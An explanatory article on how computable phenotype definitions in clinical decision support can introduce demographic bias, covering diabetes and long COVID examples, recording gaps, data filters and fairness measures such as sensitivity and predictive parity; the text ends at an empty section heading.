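# Phenotype definitions in clinical decision support and the risk of demographic bias

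## How a phenotype definition turns a medical record into a recommendation

A phenotype definition is a computable specification for determining, from a patient's medical record, whether the patient has a particular condition or trait. Many authors call it a computable phenotype. Geneticists use "phenotype" for an organism's observable characteristics, but in medical informatics the word now covers nearly anything a researcher might want to look up about a patient, from diabetes to smoking. Hospitals and software developers build phenotype definitions into clinical decision support, the software that gives clinicians or health systems patient-specific alerts, risk scores or recommendations.

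What clinical decision support software recommends for people with diabetes depends on an earlier step that identifies, with some errors, who has diabetes. Medical records capture illness less completely in some demographic groups than in others, so a phenotype definition applied the same way to everyone can miss a larger share of the sick people in one group, who then don't get the alert or referral. This is one form of demographic bias, a systematic difference between demographic groups in a definition's or model's errors, or in the recommendations that follow from them.

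### What the record holds

An electronic health record is the file that a clinic or hospital keeps on each patient. Wells, Downs and Ostasiewski (2022), in *Using Electronic Health Records for the Learning Health System*, note that these records first served clinical care and later focused mainly on billing, which explains much of what they contain. The record gives the date of each visit and its setting, such as a ward or an emergency department. Clinicians and coders add diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases. In its tenth edition, the codes for type 2 diabetes begin with E11. Prescriptions, laboratory results and measurements such as blood pressure are separate entries. The rest is free-text notes in which clinicians describe symptoms, doubts and plans.

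Few of these fields look the same from one hospital's system to the next. According to Richesson, Wiley and colleagues in *Definitions*, a chapter of a textbook on clinical trials, this is why most phenotype definitions rely on some mixture of diagnosis codes, drug names and laboratory values. Even a diagnosis code can appear in several places in a record. *Demographics, medication use, and admission characteristics of patients hospitalized with diabetes* compared hospital codes in Ontario with a manual review of charts. A diabetes code in any position on the list of diagnoses identified 95.9% of the patients with diabetes, while a code in the main position alone identified 80.3%.

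This information enters the record only if a patient can see a clinician, and the clinician notices the problem and writes it down. Richesson and colleagues therefore call the data in health records "by definition incomplete—and often biased".

### Building a definition of type 2 diabetes

Type 2 diabetes is the usual teaching example, partly because three kinds of evidence point to it. The simplest definition uses only one of them and counts a patient as having type 2 diabetes if the record contains at least one E11 code. The acceptable codes form a value set, which is the list of codes, drugs or results that a phenotype definition counts as evidence. This version is easy to run and explain. But Wells and colleagues warn that clinicians sometimes enter a diabetes code before the patient meets the formal criteria, or enter the code for the wrong type. The definition also misses patients who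 have the disease but whose records never received a code.

A second value set can hold the diabetes drugs, such as metformin, glipizide and acarbose. Joining it to the first with OR adds patients who have a prescription but no code. It also adds some people without diabetes, since doctors commonly prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder. The third kind of evidence is a blood test, haemoglobin A1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. A result of 6.5% or more suggests diabetes. The test can identify people with undiagnosed diabetes, but only if somebody ordered it.

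The diabetes registry that Wells and colleagues built at Atrium Health Wake Forest Baptist, a health system in North Carolina, shows how much the choice between AND and OR matters. They deliberately used broad criteria to capture possible diabetes of any type, and they also counted a random blood sugar of 200 mg/dL or more as meeting the laboratory criterion.

| Evidence of possible diabetes in the record | Patients |
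|---|---|
| Diagnosis code | 84,755 |
| Laboratory result | 90,967 |
| Prescription | 84,165 |
| At least one of the three | 128,218 |
| At least two of the three (calculated from the other rows) | 80,910 |
| All three | 50,759 |

Each kind of evidence alone selects a similar number of patients, but the groups differ substantially. Accepting any one of the three (OR) selects two and a half times as many patients as requiring all three (AND).

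A working compromise appears in *Performance of a computable phenotype for identification of patients with diabetes* (2019), a study at four sites of PCORnet, an American network for research on health records. Its rule accepts any two of the three kinds of evidence. In outline:

(type 2 code AND diabetes drug) OR (type 2 code AND HbA1c ≥ 6.5%) OR (diabetes drug AND HbA1c ≥ 6.5%)

A definition that accepts any single piece of evidence would select a man with one HbA1c result of 7.1% whose doctor has neither coded diabetes nor prescribed anything for it. The two-of-three rule would leave him out. It would also correctly leave out a woman without diabetes who takes metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome, whom the looser definition would wrongly select. A hospital could reasonably defend either definition. The PCORnet study also required signs of health care use in each of the two previous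 years, which makes the data more dependable but excludes people who rarely see a doctor.

NOT handles the exclusions. Type 1 diabetes is a different disease that also raises HbA1c, so a definition of type 2 might exclude anyone with a type 1 code. This is less reliable than it sounds because many records contain codes for both. In *Automated detection and classification of type 1 versus type 2 diabetes*, researchers checked such codes in a sample of 210 people. Of those with two or more type 1 codes and any number of type 2 codes, only about 57% had type 1, though the margin of error was wide (33% to 86%). Excluding people for having type 1 codes could therefore remove many who have type 2.

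Experts who follow all these steps still arrive at different definitions. In *Assessing the Effect of Electronic Health Record Data Quality on Identifying Patients*, Sood, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied four published definitions of type 2 diabetes and one from their own institution to 207,813 patients at Johns Hopkins, all of whom had some sign of diabetes in their records. The strictest definition selected 77,977 people and the broadest 139,832. Only 23% of the patients met all five. The team had no independent check on who had type 2 diabetes, so they could measure how much the definitions disagreed but could not determine which was right.

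The same team then deleted diagnosis codes at random. With every code gone, a codes-only definition from Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, selected nobody, while the broadest definition still selected about 60% of its original patients through drugs and test results. Codes are not missing at random in real records, but the experiment shows that the harm from a missing code depends heavily on what other evidence the definition accepts.

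### Rules, trained models and clinical notes

All the definitions so far are rules that people wrote by hand, and such rules can be long. The type 2 diabetes definition from eMERGE, an American network that links health records to genetic data, has five pathways by which a patient can count as a case. *Understanding Circe-be Logic Through Capr for Generating Complex Cohort Definitions* (2022), from the international research collaboration OHDSI (Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics), describes them. A clinician can still read such a rule line by line and see why it selected a given patient.

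The alternative is to train a statistical model to recognise the condition. OHDSI's *Defining Cohorts* describes these definitions as probabilistic because the model gives each patient a probability of having the condition. Someone then has to choose the cut-off above which a patient counts as a case. Training also requires examples with known answers. Ideally, these come from a reference standard, the best available judgement of who has the condition, usually based on chart review, testing or patient report. Chart review is slow, so developers often train on a silver standard, a substitute built from the same records. *Generate Analysis-Ready Data for Real-world Evidence*, a 2023 tutorial, describes silver-standard labels as easy to extract for every patient but imperfect as measurements. If a silver standard counts diagnosis codes, any gaps in the coding carry over into the labels.

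Clinical notes can supply information missing from the coded fields. A definition may search them for phrases or use language-processing software that can tell "has diabetes" from "mother had diabetes". Notes help most with conditions that clinicians describe more readily than they code. *Case Identification of Depression in Inpatient Electronic Medical Records*, a review of 20 papers, found that definitions based on diagnosis codes had lower sensitivity than those that used only other parts of the record. But many hospitals withhold notes from researchers for privacy reasons, and a method tuned to one hospital's writing habits may do badly in another, according to *PhenoFit* (Wiley, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025), a framework for judging whether a definition suits a new purpose.

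Several shared libraries store phenotype definitions for others to reuse. PheKB, which grew out of eMERGE, describes itself in *What is the Phenotype KnowledgeBase?* as a place where teams build, validate and share definitions. OHDSI keeps a library for databases that use its common format. The library run by HDR UK, a British national health data institute, lists 3,738 phenotypes and 2,076 code lists in *A Reference Catalogue of Human Diseases*. It does not try to standardise them, so it may hold several definitions of the same disease for users to choose from.

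Choosing a definition is hard. Wiley and colleagues cite reviews that counted 66 definitions of asthma and 30 of heart failure. Some of the heart failure definitions include only patients whose hearts pump out less than 40% of the blood they hold with each beat, which excludes a whole form of the disease, though the definitions' names don't indicate this. Other definitions are too vague to reproduce. One that accepts "any abnormal" HbA1c, for example, leaves each hospital to choose its own threshold. As for accuracy, *A Systematic Review to Summarize and Critically Appraise Existing Phenotype Libraries* examined 17 libraries in 2026 and found that only some reported any validation.

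### Measuring accuracy

To validate a definition, clinicians usually review a sample of charts and compare their judgement with the definition's classification. In *Identifying Pediatric Long COVID*, for instance, reviewers judged that 239 of 651 young patients had long COVID. The definition selected 318 patients, including 156 of those 239.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the definition selects. Here it is 156 of 239, or 65%, so the definition missed about a third of the people with the condition. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the definition leaves out, here 250 of 412, or 61%. Positive predictive value is the share of selected people who have the condition, here 156 of 318, or 49%. If a clinician received an alert for each selected patient, about half the alerts would be wrong.

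The last measure depends on how common the condition is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In the long COVID sample, 37% of patients had the condition. In a clinic where 5% did, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 8%. Definitions tested on samples where the condition is common therefore look better than they will in ordinary use. Comparisons between groups with different rates of illness need care for the same reason.

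Raising a definition's sensitivity usually lowers its specificity. *Identification of Hypertension in Electronic Health Records Through Computable Phenotype Development* tested six definitions of high blood pressure on 233 records from Indiana. Requiring one diagnosis code gave a specificity of 93.9% and a sensitivity of 46.7%, so the definition missed more than half of the people with hypertension. The broadest definition missed almost nobody with hypertension but also selected half of the people without it. The range is narrower for diabetes. *Assessing electronic health record phenotypes against gold-standard diagnostic criteria for diabetes mellitus* (Spratt, Pereira and colleagues, 2017) compared eight definitions with expert chart review at Duke and found sensitivities from 62% to 94% and specificities from 95% to 99%.

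Which error is worse depends on the use. A research team that posts invitations to every selected patient wants a high positive predictive value, while a team studying a rare disease accepts more false positives to avoid losing cases. In a live clinical system, the definition must also run quickly. Wells and colleagues describe a research definition of hypertension that accepts a code, an active prescription or three high readings over three months. They contrast it with the typical definition in a registry inside the live record, which is a diagnosis code from a visit. The Indiana figures give a rough indication of how many people such a shortcut can miss.

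Chart review has limits too, because it also applies a rule to a record. The Ontario reviewers counted a patient as having diabetes if the chart contained a doctor's diagnosis, an HbA1c of 6.5% or more, or an earlier prescription for a diabetes drug. If nobody had tested or treated a person with diabetes, the reviewers would count that person as not having it, and the 95.9% sensitivity would not reflect the missed case.

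### Diagnosis, phenotype and prediction

A phenotype definition can use only the parts of a clinician's diagnostic judgement that reached the record. Sood and colleagues observe that an algorithm may miss type 2 diabetes in a patient whom a clinician could diagnose in person despite incomplete data. A definition can also select patients it shouldn't. *Phenotype execution and modeling architecture to support disease surveillance* describes a review of 100 patients whom a diabetes definition had selected in one English general practice. The review found four errors. Two patients had a code for the wrong type of diabetes, one no longer had diabetes but nobody had coded the change, and one had a code for remission that the value set did not include. The definition did well by this test, but a review of selected patients cannot show how many others it missed.

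A phenotype definition determines whether a patient has diabetes now, or had it by some date, while a risk prediction model estimates the chance of a later event, such as a hospital admission. The two are easy to confuse when a trained phenotype model also produces a percentage, but a result of 70% from that model is the probability that the patient already has diabetes, not the risk of developing it.

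A phenotype definition often determines which patients are used to build a risk model. *Assessing the Impact of Computable Type 2 Diabetes Phenotypes* (Sood, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used five diabetes definitions to select patients for models of hospital and emergency admissions. Only 36% of the 15,338 patients met all five. The Medicare definition, which uses only codes, gave some of the best results when the predictors and admissions came from the same year, but the worst when the models predicted admissions in the following year. The differences were modest overall, but the models' performance depended partly on the choice of definition, which most users of a risk score would never see.

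### Four jobs in decision support

The most visible use of a phenotype definition is to trigger an alert. Makam, Nguyen and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying patients with diabetes and the earliest date of diagnosis*, developed a points system that combines visit diagnoses, clinical history and pharmacy data to recognise diabetes in real time, in a public hospital system with 160,872 patients. Software using such a definition could remind a doctor that a patient with diabetes is due for an eye examination. No reminder appears for a patient who scores too few points, and the doctor cannot tell from its absence whether the patient is free of diabetes or the system missed it.

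A phenotype definition can also supply the training label, the recorded outcome that a predictive model is taught to reproduce. To build a model that forecasts new diabetes, developers need past patients who did and did not develop it, and they normally use a phenotype definition to sort them. In the PCORnet study, the two-of-three rule had a positive predictive value of 96.2% for type 2 diabetes, but the version meant to identify new cases, which required no record of diabetes in the previous 365 days, had a value of only 5.8%. A model trained on those labels would learn mostly from people whose diabetes was not new.

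A model can use phenotype definitions to describe the patient as well as to define the outcome it predicts. OHDSI offers ready-made definitions for use as predictors, including type 2 diabetes, hypertension, depression and chronic kidney disease. A stroke model might use diabetes and hypertension to raise a patient's estimated risk. If the definition misses a patient's hypertension, the model treats that patient as having normal blood pressure, and the estimate will tend to be too low.

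Finally, a definition can be the standard for judging a tool. A hospital that wants to know whether its diabetes risk score works will usually count how many high-scoring patients later met a definition of diabetes. The result depends on which definition it uses. Wiley and colleagues report that algorithms for identifying heart attacks had a positive predictive value of 94.6% against one set of clinical criteria and 65.3% against another. If developers use the same definition to train and test a tool, patients whom the definition misses count as healthy both times, and the tool's failure to flag them is scored as correct.

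## Why the same illness is recorded more often in some groups than in others

When a phenotype definition misses a sick patient, the patient has usually dropped out at a particular point between falling ill and having the illness coded. People in some groups drop out at these points more often than people in others, so those groups lose a larger share of their alerts and referrals.

### Four steps from illness to code

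A woman with undiagnosed type 2 diabetes will get a diagnosis code in her record only if she reaches a clinic, someone there orders a blood test, a clinician interprets the result as diabetes, and the clinician or a coder enters the code. If any of these steps fails, a definition that relies on codes will count her as not having diabetes.

The share of cases that reach the record is the product of four probabilities, each taken among the people who got through the step before:

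share recorded = P(reaches care) × P(tested) × P(diagnosed) × P(coded)

Suppose each of the four steps succeeds for 95% of the sick people in one group and 88% in another. An audit of any single step could easily overlook a gap of seven points, but the record would contain 81% of the cases in the first group (0.95⁴) and only 60% in the second (0.88⁴). If 10% of each group had diabetes, and the definition selected nobody without it, the recorded prevalence (the share of a group that the definition selects) would be 8.1% in the first group and 6.0% in the second. Anyone who took those figures at face value would wrongly conclude that diabetes was less common in the second group.

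In practice, the steps fail at different rates, and a reliable step cannot make up for an unreliable one. If only half of a group's sick people reach care, at most half of its cases will be recorded, however careful the coders are.

The obstacles to recording an illness differ from step to step. Agniel, Kohane and Weber note in *Biases in electronic health record data* (2018) that dozens of studies have found less screening among patients with cancer who live far from a treatment centre. At the testing step, *Analysis of Missingness Scenarios for Observational Health Data* describes hospital protocols that call for certain measurements only in certain conditions, and tests that doctors order but nobody carries out because of staff or equipment shortages. Undertesting (testing one group less often than another at the same level of risk) also distorts the data from which predictive models learn.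 Financial incentives can also affect coding. Agniel and colleagues cite research in which payments for depression screening greatly increased new diagnoses, presumably by changing what doctors looked for and wrote down rather than how many people were depressed.

### What a blank in the record means

In 2013 the informatics researchers George Hripcsak and David Albers argued that a health record is a product of the process of care and "not a direct reflection of the patient and physiology" (quoted in Timmerman Report's *Why learning from electronic health records is so appealing and so hard*, 2020). In one database they cite, 2% of the patients with a missing eye had a note describing a normal examination of both eyes. Errors like this come from stock phrases that clinicians enter by reflex and copy from one note to the next, rather than from random typing mistakes.

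The same process determines what is missing from a record. Whether something is recorded depends on the patient's care as well as their health, which is called informative presence. Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, illustrate this with two patients. One has a single blood pressure reading, which happened to be taken when the pressure was at its highest. The other has no readings, because the pressure stayed normal and neither patient nor clinician saw a reason to measure it. Someone reading the second record could infer normal blood pressure from the missing readings only if they knew why none were taken.

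Sicker people generally have more data in their records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics, using the scale on which anaesthetists grade general health. Severely ill patients (class 4) had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients (class 1), and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders.

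Agniel and colleagues tested how much information the pattern of care contains by itself. For 669,452 patients from two Boston hospitals, they tried to predict three-year survival from one type of laboratory test at a time. Some models used the test's result, and others used only its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test of the same kind. All the models accounted for age, sex and race. The result or the timing improved the prediction for 174 types of test, and the timing was the better predictor for 118 of those.

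Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%, compared with 93.0% for patients with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% for those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless a patient worries them, so a test at that hour usually reflects their concern even when the result is normal.

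For most tests, patients who had the test were less likely to survive than patients who didn't. But for 22 tests, including cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen, patients who had the test were more likely to survive. Doctors at these hospitals typically order these two tests at routine checkups, so having a cholesterol result is partly a sign that the patient gets checkups.

The models were deliberately crude, the data came from 2005 and 2006, and some blood values vary naturally over the day, so the result for the 118 tests does not show how much timing would add to a serious risk score. The researchers did not compare demographic groups, but their result matters for demographic bias because a missing test can mean that the patient felt well or had no doctor. If missing tests mostly reflect good health in one group and poor access to care in another, a model that treats them all the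 same way will be wrong more often about the second group. *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research* warns against the same mistake with diagnosis codes, since people with more medical visits have more chances to receive a diagnosis.

### The clauses that let bias in

Gaps in the record do the most damage when a definition requires the missing information. *Assessing Phenotype Definitions for Algorithmic Fairness* (Sun, Bhave and colleagues, 2022) describes three biases, each arising from a different kind of requirement.

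Diagnosis bias prevents or delays diagnosis, often because a disease presents differently in different groups. Men having a heart attack are more likely than women to complain of chest pain, while women are more likely to report pain elsewhere. A phenotype definition with a clause requiring a typical symptom, such as chest pain as the main complaint, will therefore find a smaller share of the women. Deleting the clause allows the definition to find women whose doctors recognised the heart attack anyway, but not a woman whose doctor blamed indigestion and sent her home, because her record contains no heart attack code.

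Treatment bias, which prevents or delays appropriate treatment, affects phenotype definitions that require a prescription. Sun and colleagues cite a study of the US health system for military veterans (the VA), in which Black patients were less likely than white patients to receive several drugs that protect the heart, including statins. A definition of high cholesterol that requires proof of treatment would therefore tend to miss a larger share of Black patients with the condition than of white patients. Such requirements are fairly common. One highly cited definition of type 2 diabetes in the same paper requires a diagnosis, a drug and an HbA1c measurement. Requiring a prescription in the four-step example would add a fifth step, and at the same rates the shares of cases found would fall to 77% and 53%.

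When one group has fewer recorded prescriptions, a definition that requires a prescription misses more of that group's cases than one that also accepts a diagnosis code alone. Suppose 80% of the people with diabetes in each of two groups have a diagnosis code, while 80% of the first group and 60% of the second have a prescription. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, a definition that requires both finds 64% of cases in the first group and 48% in the second, while one that accepts either finds 96% and 92%. In real records, codes and prescriptions tend to occur together, so accepting either would help less than this.

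Access bias arises when people can't get into the health system, and definitions that require a particular type of visit make it worse. A definition that accepts a diagnosis only from an outpatient clinic can exclude people who rely on emergency departments for their ordinary care. Conversely, of the five published definitions of Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, that Sun and colleagues examined, two counted only diagnoses from hospital stays or emergency visits, so they would leave out a patient whose specialist keeps the disease under control in a clinic. Another definition required five Crohn's diagnoses within four years, which is easy to meet for someone with regular appointments but hard for someone who changes insurer or moves between hospitals.

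### Requiring a complete record

Because records have gaps, many researchers keep only the patients whose records look complete. In *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011) reran a study of pneumonia for which they already had reliable answers, and found that errors in a minority of cases substantially changed the measured death rate. Narrowing the set of patients improved the result, but they warned that a much narrower set might have its own biases, which would be difficult to estimate.

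Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*, examined which patients such filters exclude. They defined 16 filters, such as requiring demographic details or a laboratory test, and applied every possible combination to the records of 12 million patients at seven American health systems. The filters overlapped heavily, so requiring one kind of data also selected for patients who had other kinds. Only 35.0% of all patients had a recorded diagnosis, compared with 90.9% of those with at least one medication.

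Hospital records alone could not show whether the discarded patients had incomplete data. The team therefore ran the filters on a separate insurance database of seven million members, which can capture care from more than one provider. Most of the filters selected people who were older and more often female. They could also remove many people whose data were complete, because a healthy person with no prescriptions has a short but complete record.

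Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (*Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, 2025) repeated the exercise with 19 filters and looked at race and ethnicity. At Cedars-Sinai, a large medical centre in Los Angeles, 16 of the 19 filters removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of white patients. The longer the required observation period, the more patients every other racial group lost relative to the white group.

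The pattern was less uniform elsewhere. At Columbia University's medical centre in New York, 10 of the filters removed a larger share of non-Hispanic than Hispanic patients. In All of Us, an American research programme that deliberately enrols under-represented groups, the pattern was similar for most groups. Race was unknown for 36% of the Cedars-Sinai patients and 60% of those at Columbia, and the filters removed these patients at the highest rate. With millions of records, even a small difference is statistically significant, so the count of 16 filters out of 19 is a better guide to the direction of the bias at Cedars-Sinai than to its size.

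Phenotype definitions often contain an unlabeled filter for health care use, such as the PCORnet study's requirement that patients had received care recently. Sun and colleagues suggest that requiring a year of continuous observation could lower sensitivity for Black patients who have less contact with the health system, and that developers should consider dropping the requirement if it does.

### Who received the long COVID code

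Long COVID gives researchers an unusual chance to study how a diagnosis code is used from its first day. The condition involves symptoms such as fatigue, breathlessness and "brain fog" that persist, return or first appear four weeks or more after a coronavirus infection. Patients were already using the name in the spring of 2020, but American clinicians had no specific code for it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a placeholder, B94.8, which also covers the after-effects of many other infectious diseases. The dedicated code, U09.9 ("Post COVID-19 condition, unspecified"), followed in October 2021. *Characterization and validation of EHR computable phenotypes for Long COVID* summarises the official guidance, which is to add the code as a secondary diagnosis when a patient with confirmed or suspected past COVID-19 has new or persistent problems attributable to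 it, a decision that depends heavily on the clinician's judgement.

Pfaff, Madlock-Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Coding long COVID*, studied early use of the long COVID diagnosis code in the National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), a government-hosted collection of records from more than 16 million people. Between October 2021 and late May 2022, 36,880 living patients at 34 health systems received the code. They set aside 3,098 patients who first received it during a hospital stay, because their long COVID was hard to separate from the reason for their admission. They compared the remaining 33,782 with all patients at the same sites who had tested positive for the virus.

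| Characteristic | Patients with code U09.9 | All infected patients at the same sites |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 66.9% | 55.6% |
| White | 71.8% | 61.1% |
| Non-Hispanic | 79.6% | 74.8% |
| Lives in an area with low poverty | 29.6% | 26.3% |
| Lives in an area with low unemployment | 19.2% | 16.1% |
| Lives in an area where few adults have public insurance | 36.5% | 31.5% |

Pfaff and colleagues think it unlikely that these differences reflect who really had long COVID. They find a lower rate of long COVID in deprived areas implausible, since those areas had higher rates of COVID-19 cases and deaths, and they suspect unequal access to care. This explanation is reasonable, but the comparison group already consists of infected people, so a higher infection rate in deprived areas doesn't establish how often an infection there leads to long COVID. The two groups also don't match exactly. About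 37% of the coded patients had no infection date in the data, probably because they had tested at home or elsewhere outside the health system. Race was missing for about 11% of the coded patients, and the team doubts that such gaps are random.

Health systems also differed in how readily they used the code. One attendee at a CDC question session about the code suggested this was because "physicians don't speak coding". Of the 76 sites in N3C, 21 had no U09.9 codes in their data, either because they weren't using the code or because they hadn't sent recent records. Among the 34 sites in the study, some started using the code sooner than others.

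*Characterization of Post–COVID-19 Definitions and Clinical Coding Practices* (Maripuri, Dey and colleagues, 2024) compared use of the long COVID diagnosis code in three health systems. Its counts imply that 7.2% of infected patients received the code in the VA, 4.1% at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and 0.5% at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Within the VA, one regional network had 28.4% of the patients with the code and another had 2.4%, although part of that difference may reflect the networks' size. The illness itself is unlikely to have varied this much, and chart reviewers found that in all three systems most patients who met a clinical definition of long COVID had not been given the code.

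Differences like these can produce a racial gap even if every clinic treats its own patients evenly. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 infected patients, and each codes patients of all races at the same rate. The first codes 7% of its patients, 80% of whom are white. The second codes 0.5% of its patients, 20% of whom are white. Of the 75 patients who receive the code, 57 (76%) are white, compared with 50% of all infected patients. The N3C figures pool 34 systems, so some of the skew towards white patients could have arisen this way. It would still be a gap in recording, and software that relied on the code would still miss patients at hospitals that rarely use it, but retraining doctors there to treat all races alike would not fix it.

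Comparisons within a single system avoid the problem, but their results differ. In the VA, Black patients made up 22.4% of infected patients but 16.3% of those with the long COVID code. In Pittsburgh, they made up 10.1% of infected patients and 14.5% of those with the code. At Beth Israel Deaconess, race was missing for half of the infected patients, so the comparison there is nearly useless. There is very strong evidence that recording of long COVID varies, but the evidence that it consistently disadvantages Black patients is mixed.

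### When the difference is real

Some diseases are more common in some groups than in others. Sun and colleagues note that researchers have identified biological reasons why many autoimmune disorders, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues, are more common in women than in men. Health records could show the same pattern if a disease were equally common in two groups but recorded less often in one of them.

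Suppose a hospital's records show an autoimmune disease in 1.2% of women and 0.4% of men. If nobody has the diagnosis code by mistake, each figure is the true prevalence multiplied by the share of cases recorded, and both of those are unknown. The disease could affect 1.5% of women and 0.5% of men, with the hospital recording 80% of cases in both groups. The figures would be the same if the disease affected 1.5% of both sexes and the hospital recorded 80% of women's cases but only about 27% of men's. Prevalence and recording could also both differ, since doctors who expect to see the disease in women may be slower to test men for it.

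Reviewing more charts won't show whether men have the disease less often or are just tested less often, because a man whom nobody tested has no result in his chart. The most direct evidence would come from examining a random sample of men and women in the same way, including people who never visit the hospital. If the threefold difference persisted, it would be real. When such a survey is too expensive, less direct signs can help. If doctors test men only when the disease is obvious, a larger share of men's tests than women's should come back positive, and men should be sicker when diagnosed. Neither sign is conclusive, because the disease may also follow a different course in men. A hospital could learn more by testing everyone for a period and seeing whether the gap closed.

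Data from outside the medical record can help show whether care was not given or just not recorded. *From Manual Search to Artificial Intelligence*, a study of chronic hives, found no relevant prescription in the records of 29.7% of diagnosed patients. It could not determine whether those patients had gone untreated or had received treatment that the record didn't capture, and concluded that only a link to external prescribing data could distinguish the two. *Comparison and bias analysis of medically attended acute gastroenteritis incidence estimates* compared patients' survey answers with their medical records and found that the codes in the records had a sensitivity of only 36% against what patients reported. The study calls this poor agreement but does not treat 36% as the true sensitivity, because people also misremember their visits.

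Adjusting for the number of visits is an easier but weaker check. *Unveiling health disparities*, which compared diagnoses in transgender patients with those in matched controls, explains that the adjustment often fails because some conditions are much easier to detect and record than others. Transgender patients may see doctors more often, partly for gender-affirming care, and so be diagnosed with conditions that other people have but never report. Their conditions may also go undiagnosed when a clinician wrongly attributes an unrelated complaint to their being transgender. The first effect raises recorded prevalence and the second lowers it, so equal recorded prevalence would not prove that the records were equally good.

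The sex difference in long COVID remains uncertain for the same reasons. Women were heavily over-represented among the coded patients in N3C. But *Rates of ICD-10 Code U09.9 Documentation and Clinical Characteristics of VA Patients* reports that, among 388,980 infected veterans, 4.80 of every 100 men and 4.76 of every 100 women received the code within six months. Female veterans may differ from other women, and the VA may differ from other health systems in who comes forward with symptoms. To find out whether women get long COVID more often, researchers would have to ask infected men and women the same questions at the same interval after infection, whether or not they had sought care. If men reported lasting symptoms as often as women but seldom saw a doctor about them, the gap in N3C would arise at the first of the four steps.

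## What it means for a phenotype definition to be biased, and how to test it

Counting the patients a phenotype definition selects in each demographic group cannot show whether the definition is biased, because the group with fewer selected patients may have less of the disease. Testing for bias requires deciding what should be equal between the groups, then determining which patients have the disease and which group each patient belongs to.

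### Three standards of equal treatment

Sun and colleagues took three standards from research on fairness in machine learning and matched each to a measure that epidemiologists already use. Demographic parity requires a definition to select the same share of each group, so that recorded prevalence is equal:

P(selected | group A) = P(selected | group B)

Here P(selected | group A) is the probability that the definition selects a randomly chosen member of group A. Calculating it doesn't require knowing who is ill, and Bargh (2026) writes in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted demographic parity for this reason. Sun and colleagues trace the standard to the American four-fifths rule, under which federal agencies generally see evidence of adverse impact when one group's selection rate is below 80%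 of the highest group's rate. Sun and colleagues think demographic parity can suit definitions of hospital stays, or of outpatient referrals for common conditions.

Demographic parity misleads when a disease really is more common in one group. A perfect definition of an autoimmune disorder that mostly affects women would fail the test, and a definition could pass only by missing women or wrongly selecting men. Bargh therefore urges people to check whether the true rates differ before relying on demographic parity.

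Equality of opportunity looks only at people who have the condition and requires equal sensitivity:

P(selected | ill, group A) = P(selected | ill, group B)

Equality of opportunity is the natural standard when the main harm is missing somebody, as with an eye examination reminder. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends much the same for a screening test that leads only to a second look. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, chose it to check a definition of depression, because clinicians often detect illness less in some high-risk groups and the benefit of a diagnosis often outweighs the potential harm. But equality of opportunity ignores false positives, so a useless definition that selected every patient in the hospital would meet the standard, with a sensitivity of 100% in both groups.

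Predictive parity starts from the selected patients and requires equal positive predictive value:

P(ill | selected, group A) = P(ill | selected, group B)

In its full form, predictive parity also requires that patients whom the definition leaves out be equally likely to be free of the condition across demographic groups. Predictive parity makes sense when acting on a false positive is harmful, for instance when selected patients receive a treatment with serious side effects. It also lets clinicians give an alert the same weight whichever group the patient belongs to.

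But predictive value falls as a condition becomes rarer, so a definition that makes errors at the same rates in both groups can still fail this standard. A definition with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% would have a predictive value of 89.9% in a group where 10% of people are ill and 62.0% in a group where 2% are. Gao and Gronsbell gave predictive value less weight in their comparison for this reason.

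### Why predictive value alone misses the gap

Suppose a hospital applies one definition to two groups of 10,000 people, and 1,000 people in each group have the condition. The definition's specificity is 99% in both groups, but its sensitivity is 80% in group A and 60% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correctly selected | 800 | 600 |
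| Missed | 200 | 400 |
| Wrongly selected (1% of 9,000) | 90 | 90 |
| All selected | 890 | 690 |
| Recorded prevalence | 8.9% | 6.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 89.9% | 87.0% |

The definition misses twice as many ill people in group B as in group A, but the predictive values differ by only three points. Predictive value is calculated only from the people the definition selected, 890 in group A and 690 in group B, so it excludes the 600 ill people who were missed. The extra misses in group B lower its predictive value only indirectly, because each group has 90 false positives and they make up a slightly larger share of group B's smaller total. If the sensitivity in group B fell to 30%, its predictive value would still be 77%.

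A validation study might not detect the three-point difference. If reviewers read 100 charts of selected patients from each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about nine points.

Many developers nevertheless report only predictive value, because reviewers can estimate it by reading a modest number of selected charts. Sun and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that validated definitions of heart attack. All 33 estimated predictive value, but only 11 estimated sensitivity and 5 estimated specificity. Results broken down by demographic group are even rarer.

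Demographic parity reveals the problem in this example, since 6.9% is 78% of 8.9%, just under the four-fifths threshold. But this works only because the condition is equally common in the two groups. Suppose instead that 13.4% of group B were ill, with the same sensitivity and specificity as before. The definition would then select about 890 people from group B, the same as from group A, and its predictive value there would be 90.3%, slightly better than in group A. The definition would look fair by both demographic parity and predictive value, although it would miss about 536 ill people in group B and 200 in group A. This could easily happen to a group with more illness and worse access to care.

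### Why the standards conflict

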